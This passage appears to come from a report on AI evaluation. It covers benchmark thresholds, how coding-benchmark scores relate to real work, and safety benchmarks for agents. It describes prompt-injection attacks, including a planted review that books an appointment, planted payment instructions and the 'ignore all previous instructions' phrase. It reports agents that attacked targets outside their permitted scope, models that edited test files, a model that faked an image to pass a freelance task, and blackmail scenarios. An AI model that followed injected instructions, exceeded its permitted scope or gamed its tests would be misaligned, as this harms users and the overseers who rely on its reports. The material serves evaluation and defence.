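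Instructions alone are not enough to contain an agent. AISI's instructions listed several systems as out of bounds but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began, then contained it within about an hour. Evaluators need technical barriers and monitoring that can stop a run quickly, especially when they have switched off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability. However, AISI had allowed internet access to match what real attackers have, so stronger isolation would make such tests less realistic.

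The incidents also give some reason to doubt the common view that ranges overstate real-world ability. Ranges probably overstate how well an agent would perform against an alert security team, but many real systems have no such team, and the website in Irregular's test appears to have had a basic flaw. A range without defenders may be a fair model of a poorly defended target, although one website is little evidence of how common such targets are.

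### Should a threshold be a score?

The main argument for a numerical threshold is that it commits the developer in advance. Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic's CB-2 decision because nobody had said what result would put a model over the threshold. Outsiders can check a published number, and a developer under commercial pressure cannot easily reinterpret it. Automated tests are also practical to run on every new version of a model, which matters because, as AISI notes, abilities can jump between versions without a new release.

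The hardest problem is choosing the threshold. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" in biology, and in its Astra card it calls setting them "difficult" for three new tests. It based those three thresholds partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For a test of correcting laboratory errors, it used the 80th percentile among 12 scientists with PhDs, which was 36.4%. Another 12 scientists could easily have produced a different figure. Even a perfectly measured human score would not show how much help a model must give before an attack becomes likely.

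The benchmark may also change while the threshold stays the same. Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (9.6%) in July and 34 of 226 (15.0%) in the September comparison. The same model would have been below a fixed threshold of 12% in the July report and above it in the September one. By September, OpenAI had also retired CVE-Bench and its own puzzles because models had mastered them, and had replaced VulnLMP with other tests, including the expert-led ones.

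Chance can also put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose a policy required safeguards for any model that finished The Last Ones in at least 5 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 50% would fall short 38% of the time. If one success were enough, the policy would catch that model 99.9% of the time and a model with a true rate of 30% about 97% of the time, but it would also flag a model with a true rate of only 5% in 40% of cases. That rate of false alarms is high for a rule that delays a release, but acceptable for one that only requires closer testing and temporary controls.

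A low score threshold therefore works better as a trigger for investigation than as the definition of danger. OpenAI roughly followed this pattern in its August response, taking precautions based on early results and making a decision based on expert tests. But it did not say beforehand which results would trigger the precautions or what evidence would have cleared Astra. It could publish both before testing the next model. For example, it could commit to treating a model as Critical if the model breaks into the current release of a hardened browser without human guidance.

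## Whether success on a benchmark carries over to real work

External validity is the degree to which a result from one setting holds in another. A company that picks an agent by its benchmark score relies on it, because the company expects the agent that did best on the test to do best on its own work. Benchmark tasks differ from that work in at least five ways:

- **Clear statements.** A benchmark's author tries to write down everything the agent needs. A request from a colleague often depends on things nobody has written down.
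- **Automatic grading.** A program checks only what someone could express as a test, which usually excludes readable code and good documentation.
- **One attempt.** The agent normally submits once, while a programmer revises after a review.
- **No colleagues.** The agent has nobody to ask and nobody whose work might conflict with its own.
- **No lasting consequences.** The evaluator deletes the container afterwards. A company may have to maintain the code for years.

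Clearly stated tasks and automatic grading tend to make a benchmark easier than the job, but giving the agent only one attempt and nobody to ask makes it harder. We therefore can't tell from these differences alone whether scores overstate or understate how useful an agent is.

Some newer benchmarks use tasks that people are paid to do. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them, including GDPval, and said they expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean an agent could take over a whole profession.

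### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In March 2026, METR published a study of what automatic grading misses. It recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI, although they may have guessed some from the style.

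The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. In the main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automated grader.

Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, and these accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure:

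$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of patches accepted}}{0.68}$$

A model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%, because its patches were accepted half as often as the human developers' patches. The automated grader passes all the human patches, so the adjustment doesn't change its scores.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. The unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below it. Together, these gaps imply an average automated score of about 58%, an acceptance rate of 23% and an adjusted rate of 33%. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. Based on these averages, they would reject about 42% with the adjustment and 61% without it.

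The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches. A 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between 16 and 29 points. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. If the maintainers recognised some of the human patches as ones their projects had merged, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. Neither problem is big enough to remove the gap.

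The maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other code and for not fixing the reported problem. A patch that ignores the project's style may need only a quick edit, but one that doesn't fix the bug is a false pass, and a company that trusted the tests would not notice it. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

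METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the style problems. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they would normally run. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current models.

There is only weak evidence that the gap between automated scores and acceptance is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn acceptance rose faster than automated scores.

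Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expects such gaps to close quickly. He argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. At that rate, a twofold gap would close within six months and a tenfold gap in 10 to 20 months. This assumes that the code quality that maintainers care about improves as fast as other abilities, and the trend result is too weak to show whether it does.

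### Whether AI saves programmers time

A patch that maintainers reject may still have saved a developer time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that measured directly how long tasks took. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

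Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economics experts had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, so a company that relies on its staff's impressions could get even the direction of the effect wrong.

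Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, the AI's unreliable output, and the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about the code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its output.

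According to METR, models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. This is compatible with a slowdown in the trial, because the benchmark measures how often an agent succeeds, while the trial compared a developer using AI with an expert working without it. Someone new to a project works more slowly, so they could gain from help that would only delay its maintainer.

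METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the ten returning developers were 18% faster with AI (with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and that the new recruits were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. If a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time on a third of them but makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 17%. The trial will find no saving if the developer holds back that third. Some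 developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, gives some support to this explanation. It estimates a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. METR's February progress report concludes that newer models probably speed developers up materially, but the trial can no longer show by how much.

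### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can complete a paid project from start to finish. Its 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers on Upwork, include 3D models, floor plans, animations and data analysis. Each has a client's brief, the files the client supplied and the work a professional delivered. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

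Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Across all the agents, evaluators judged 46% of the work to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete, and they found corrupted files in 18%. One typical failure was an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one.

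By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best rate, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Citing the index, IT Brew later reported that top models from OpenAI and Anthropic produce passable work about a fifth of the time. On 240 projects, a rate of 15.8% has a 95% interval of about 12% to 21%, so the increase could be partly due to chance.

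The set-up also improved between launch and July. The newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The rise from 2.5% therefore reflects both better models and better scaffolds. It is still good evidence that people can get more from the best available system than they could at launch.

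The July results also show that an automatic grader can badly misjudge this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, the judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, while people gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to discover this.

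Agents did not fail more often on the freelance projects that had taken people longer, so a time horizon measured on software tasks does little to predict which freelance jobs an agent can do.

The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working as part of a team, so it provides almost no evidence about how well agents would manage projects. It also excludes some work that evaluators could not easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Agents may do better at that work, so a company that mainly needs code would probably see a rate higher than 16%.

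### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied what developers produced after adopting AI. They used GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers to compare each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives their estimates for the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work unsupervised.

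| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair because, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for unsupervised agents, which can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

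Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with fresh effort. If AI multiplies the earlier output by *A* and the effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

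Here *θ* measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier output, and *σ* measures how easily more of that output can replace effort. They estimate *σ* at 0.25, so *ρ* is −3 and extra code is a poor substitute for review. If *θ* is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the supply of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

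Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps grew in most of the four software marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. They could not tell whether this was because the new apps were worse or because people needed time to find them.

The developers chose when to adopt AI, and people may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period. To check for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two coding tools without AI and found very small effects. Their data cover public projects but not software that companies write for internal use. Quartz (2026) adds that code written today may ship months later, so part of the gap may be due to delay.

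### Why no fixed conversion exists

Each design answers a different question:

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review (METR's maintainers) | Whether finished work meets the standard of the people responsible for it | Time saved, and what the agent could do with feedback |
| Randomised trial (Becker and colleagues) | Whether AI caused people to work faster or slower | People who refuse to work without AI |
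| Paid projects (Mazeika and colleagues) | Whether an agent can do a whole job alone | Partial help, and work with clients or teams |
| Observed output (Demirer and colleagues) | What a large number of people produce after adopting AI | Private software and most aspects of quality |

Across these studies, producing plausible work was much easier than producing work that someone would accept or use. Maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests, developers spent time correcting AI suggestions, agents delivered incomplete projects without detecting that they were incomplete, and extra code accumulated before release.

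The studies do not give a common number because they measure different quantities: a share of patches, a change in working time, a share of projects and a change in releases. Even the maintainer study, which comes closest to a direct comparison, is consistent with more than one rule for adjusting automated scores. Subtracting 24 points from every score and multiplying every score by 0.58 both fit the study's averages. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 was 80.9%, which subtraction lowers to 57% and multiplication to 47%. For a model that scores 20%, subtraction gives a negative number.

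The gap also varied by project: 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A company's own gap could fall inside or outside that range, depending on its standards. The most reliable way to measure it is to have the people who would review an agent's work grade a sample of it, mixed with human work, as METR did.

### Whether people make agents more useful than their scores

Benchmarks may also understate an agent's usefulness, because most give it no help, while at work people steer it and correct its mistakes. A rejected patch may need only a small change. METR's data suggest that, of the passing patches maintainers rejected, they rated about a third as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

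Whether it pays to use an imperfect agent depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a person needs time *T* to do a task alone, and the agent succeeds with probability *q*. The person spends time *c* on instructing the agent and checking the result, and starts again from nothing if the agent has failed. Using the agent saves time on average when

$$c + (1-q)T < T, \quad \text{or} \quad c < qT$$

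If an agent has a 40% chance of completing a two-hour task, trying it saves time on average when instructing it and checking its work take less than 48 minutes. The user gains more if they can reuse part of a failed attempt, but may lose more than the agent ever saved if they miss a fault.

Freelance projects look favourable by this rule, because evaluators needed only 11 minutes on average to judge a result, but they could compare it with a professional's version, which a client would not have. At a success rate of 15.8% and an average price of $633, an attempt is worth about $100 to the client, if success is equally likely on cheap and expensive projects. The spending limit for Fable 5 was $150 per project, so an attempt that used the whole budget would cost more than it was worth.

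The first developer trial is the best evidence that human help does not always make an agent useful. Those developers could guide the AI, correct it or ignore it, and they still took longer. The follow-up and the rise in releases suggest that people now gain from AI, though by much less than the growth in code would imply. An agent can therefore be more or less useful in practice than its benchmark score suggests.

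A maintainer may reject code because it is untidy, but an attacker can use an untidy exploit as long as it works. METR's 24-point gap between benchmark scores and maintainers' approval is therefore no reason to discount a high score on a hacking test. A model that fails a test on its own may also succeed with an expert guiding it, so an argument that a model can't do something dangerous also needs tests in which skilled people help it.

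## Benchmarks of safe conduct

An agent that can do a company's work may still obey a stranger's instructions or help a customer commit fraud. Benchmarks of safe conduct test for such behaviour, but each defines "safe" in its own way, so a model can look safe on one and unsafe on another.

### Four meanings of "safe"

**R-Judge** (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a model can label records of other agents' work as safe or unsafe. People labelled 52.7% of its 569 records unsafe. In one record, a user who is leaving home asks an agent to turn off the electrical devices, and the agent turns off the security cameras too. The model being tested never acts, so a good score means only that it recognises danger.

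**InjecAgent** (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. In each of its 1,054 cases, the agent receives one tool response containing such an instruction. For example, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one "review" tells the agent to book an appointment. The agent counts as safe if it doesn't carry out the attacker's instruction. Results depend heavily on the attack's wording. Adding a line that told the agent to ignore all previous instructions raised the attack success rate from 24% to 47% for GPT-4, but lowered it from 11% to 3% for Claude 2.

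**AgentDojo** (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the same kind of attack into working simulations of an office, chat service, travel agency and bank. It combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. An agent asked to pay a bill might find an instruction to send as much money as possible to the attacker. Programs check whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's.

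**AgentHarm** (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tests how agents respond to users with bad intentions. It has 110 harmful tasks that take several steps, such as finding a forger on the dark web and ordering a fake passport. The tools are harmless imitations. The grader gives partial credit for each step, and a low score counts as safe whether the agent refused or tried and failed.

A model could refuse every harmful request in AgentHarm and still follow every instruction planted in an email, because recognising a malicious user and ignoring malicious instructions in a document are different skills.

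### The July 2026 audit

A developer choosing between models may look at only one safety score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether one of these four benchmarks could stand in for another. They ran each with its official code and scoring on up to 22 models, which nine developers had released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge gave valid results for 21 models, InjecAgent for 22, AgentHarm for 19 and AgentDojo for only 5. Eighteen models had results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and the three benchmarks ranked them very differently. Six of the 18 show the pattern (higher is safer):

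| Model | R-Judge (balanced accuracy) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe records a model labels unsafe and the share of safe records it labels safe. Random guessing gives 0.5. Llama 3.1 8B is the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm but second from last on the other two benchmarks.

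The benchmarks test different behaviour, so their disagreement doesn't make any of them wrong. The disagreement is unlikely to come from the choice of test items, because the rankings barely changed when the team resampled the items. R-Judge and InjecAgent disagree even though 414 of R-Judge's original 569 records came from InjecAgent. A model's ability to spot an attack in another agent's transcript seems to be weak evidence that it can resist one itself.

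The audit also shows that a small sample can mislead. Among the first seven models tested, those that were better at recognizing R-Judge's harmless records as safe tended to be less safe on AgentHarm. The rank correlation *ρ* was −0.64, where 1 means two tests rank the models identically and −1 means they rank them in opposite order. With 18 models, it was +0.02. The apparent trade-off could easily have been chance, since a quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 give a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. The later figure is also unstable, as leaving out one developer's models at a time gives values from −0.22 to +0.39.

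The strongest agreement was between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, which makes forbidden requests using prompts designed to get round a model's training. After adjusting for general knowledge, measured by the question sets MMLU and GPQA, the correlation across 19 models was +0.72 (95% interval +0.17 to +0.97). The interval could have included zero if two models with no AgentHarm result had turned out to be very safe. Because both tests measure willingness to help with harm, the correlation supports the claim that AgentHarm measures that willingness, but not that it measures safety in general.

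Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark, so they could not measure how much the scores would change on a rerun. They planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and they describe all their analyses as exploratory. After adjusting for knowledge, they found no link between the safety scores and success at customer-service tasks. But a study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.62 or stronger, so they could easily have missed a moderate link.

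### Why always answering "unsafe" scores well

R-Judge ranks models by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall *R* (the share of unsafe records the model catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that answers "unsafe" every time catches every unsafe record, so *R* = 1. Its verdict is right whenever the record happens to be unsafe, so *P* equals the share of unsafe records, *π*. Substituting these gives

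$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

The audited version of R-Judge had 301 unsafe records out of 571, so *π* is 0.527 and the score is 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the safe records, and its balanced accuracy implies that it caught about 55% of the unsafe ones. Its F1 was 0.702, hardly better than the score for labelling every record unsafe. The difference is much larger in balanced accuracy, where o3-mini scored 0.76 and labelling every record unsafe scores 0.5.

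Yuan and colleagues compared their 11 models with random guessing, which scored 0.513. Only GPT-4o (0.745) scored higher than labelling every record unsafe would. The score for that constant answer also depends on the mix of records, and would be 0.947 if 90% of them were unsafe. A company choosing a model to monitor its agents should therefore ask what share of unsafe actions the model catches and what share of safe actions it flags, since a monitor that flags everything is useless.

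### How an incapable agent can look safe

An agent that fails at everything also fails at doing harm. On AgentHarm, the harm score is roughly

$$h = (1-r)\,c$$

where *r* is the share of tasks the agent refuses and *c* is its average score on the others. Weak models can therefore score as well as models that refuse more often, or better. Andriushchenko and colleagues report these results for plain requests without a jailbreak:

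| Model | Tasks refused | Score on tasks not refused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 62.7% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 77.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 75.5% | 29.3% | 7.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 91.0% | 13.5% |

GPT-4o mini refused more than a fifth of the tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused almost none, yet their harm scores are nearly the same. Gemini 1.0 Pro looks safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Gemini refused less often. If Gemini had been as competent as Claude on the tasks it accepted, its harm score would have been about 22%, three times its actual score.

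Counting failure as safe is reasonable for some purposes. The team wanted to know whether jailbreaks produce agents that can do harm, and a jailbroken agent that fails at its tasks is less of a threat. The jailbreak they used did produce competent agents. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score to 68.7%, and the model scored about as well on the harmful tasks it accepted as on harmless versions of them. But a low harm score that comes from incompetence may not last, because a better scaffold or the next version of the model could raise it.

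InjecAgent has a similar problem with garbled output, because it excludes invalid responses from the calculation. In the audit, Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid response in only 116 of 300 cases and resisted the attack in 32% of those. Its resistance rate would be 74% if every invalid response counted as safe, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 71%, and 12% if every one counted as a successful attack.

On AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even when they have accepted the instruction. AgentDojo offers two ways to account for this. One of its measures counts a case as a success only if the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects, so an agent that does nothing gets no credit. AgentDojo also runs the attacker's tasks by themselves as ordinary requests,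 according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). An agent's failure to make a bank transfer for an attacker is not evidence of resistance if it also cannot make one for its user.

### Safetywashing

Greater capability can also make a model look safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting general capability improvements as progress on safety. They scored 26 chat models on capability using the weighted combination of 12 capability benchmarks that best captured the differences between models. They then measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed these capability scores.

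Scores on two tests of alignment with human preferences were closely correlated with models' general capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, compared with an average of 0.68 between the capability benchmarks themselves. A developer could therefore improve its "alignment" results just by training a larger model. But this is weak evidence about agents, because the tests measure whether people or a judge model prefer a chatbot's replies, and people prefer knowledgeable replies.

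The audit's evidence on agents is mixed. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated strongly with MMLU scores (+0.71), but the share of safe records a model cleared did so only weakly (+0.16). Resistance to jailbreaks was almost unrelated to knowledge among the first 21 models (+0.08) and somewhat related among 41 (+0.34). In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse among the first 21 (−0.44), but the link was weaker among 40 (−0.16), and both intervals include zero. Models with similar knowledge scores could also behave very differently in these scenarios, with o3-mini avoiding harm in 99% of its decisions and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

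Safetywashing is therefore a more serious concern for R-Judge than for tests of what a model chooses to do. Even for R-Judge, some correlation with capability is appropriate, because recognising a phishing link takes knowledge. A company that wants a good monitor doesn't need to care whether the model's skill came from safety training or from its size, but the distinction matters when a developer cites the score as evidence that its safety training works. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out, because a test that returned random numbers would have no correlation at all.

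### Repeated attacks

A low attack success rate can give false comfort, because an attacker needs only one success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker's pass@*k* (the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts) is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Two public competitions give rough estimates of *p*. In one, held in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules, for prizes worth $171,800. They targeted 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. In one example, a medical assistant revealed another patient's records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports more than 62,000 successes, or about 3.4% of attempts. Attacks succeeded repeatedly against every model for every type of forbidden behaviour. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* puts the success rates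 against individual models between 1.5% and 6.7%.

In a newer competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid it from its user. This made success harder, so comparing the two competitions doesn't show whether models have improved.

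| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (lowest in 2026) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1.5% (lowest in 2025) | 14% | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| 6.7% (highest in 2025) | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (highest in 2026) | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent. A model might resist every attack in one situation and fall for most of them in another, in which case persistence helps less than the table suggests. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than it suggests. In the 2026 competition, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers as a group kept finding attacks that worked, although every attack may have failed in some scenarios.

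The organisers of the 2025 competition turned 4,700 of the attacks into a benchmark, which tests persistence more directly. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after one attack per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios after ten. This fits the formula fairly well, since it predicts at least 89% after ten attacks. However, these attacks had already worked on at least one model, so an attacker starting from nothing would need more attempts.

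Both competitions favoured the attackers in some ways. Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the agent's whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, which real attackers can rarely see. The researchers describe their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets, co-wrote the study, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

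More capable models are not reliably more resistant to attack. Both competitions found only a weak link between capability and resistance, and in 2025 the similarly capable o3-mini and o4-mini differed substantially in how well they resisted. A good result against a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence of resistance to new ones. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but fails against a new one. They designed AgentDojo so that researchers could keep adding attacks.

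An attacker also doesn't need to try the same victim twice. One malicious email to each of 10,000 people whose agents have a 0.5% failure rate would compromise about 50 of them.

### Conduct observed in capability tests

Some of the most informative evidence of misconduct comes from tests meant only to measure models' abilities. Models have edited test files and attacked outside systems during such tests, even though these tests, unlike CheatBench, were not designed to tempt them. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had sometimes attacked targets outside its permitted scope in a simulation.

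Such cases can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. They are poor evidence of how often that behaviour would happen in ordinary use, because evaluators often switch off safeguards and set tasks that call for hacking.

### What a deployer can conclude

A good score on a conduct benchmark shows that an agent rarely misbehaved with the set-up, tools and attacks tested. The number of tests limits how low a failure rate the score can establish. If an agent passes all of *n* independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A perfect record on AgentDojo's 629 cases would therefore still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 0.5%. The true limit is higher because the cases are not independent, as they reuse the same 97 user tasks and 27 attackers' goals.

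The test also has to match how the agent will be used. AgentDojo is more relevant for an agent that reads email from strangers, and AgentHarm for one that takes requests from the public. Many agents need both. The company should test the agent with its own tools and safeguards, since refusals in conversation may not carry over to agentic work. GPT-4o refused 73% of harmful requests in a chat version of AgentHarm, but only 50% of similar requests that involved using tools. Relying on any of these tests assumes that the agent will behave in use as it did in the test, which is doubtful if it recognised that it was being tested.

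Within these limits, a company can use the score to decide how much authority to give an agent. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a year and 0.5% succeed. If the agent can transfer no more than $50 without a person's approval, the 50 successful attacks would cost at most $2,500. If the agent can empty an account, one successful attack may be too many, and even the best rate in either competition would not justify leaving it unsupervised.

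A bad score is easier to interpret than a good one. If an agent sends money to attackers in a quarter of its tests, a company has enough evidence to deny it access to bank accounts.
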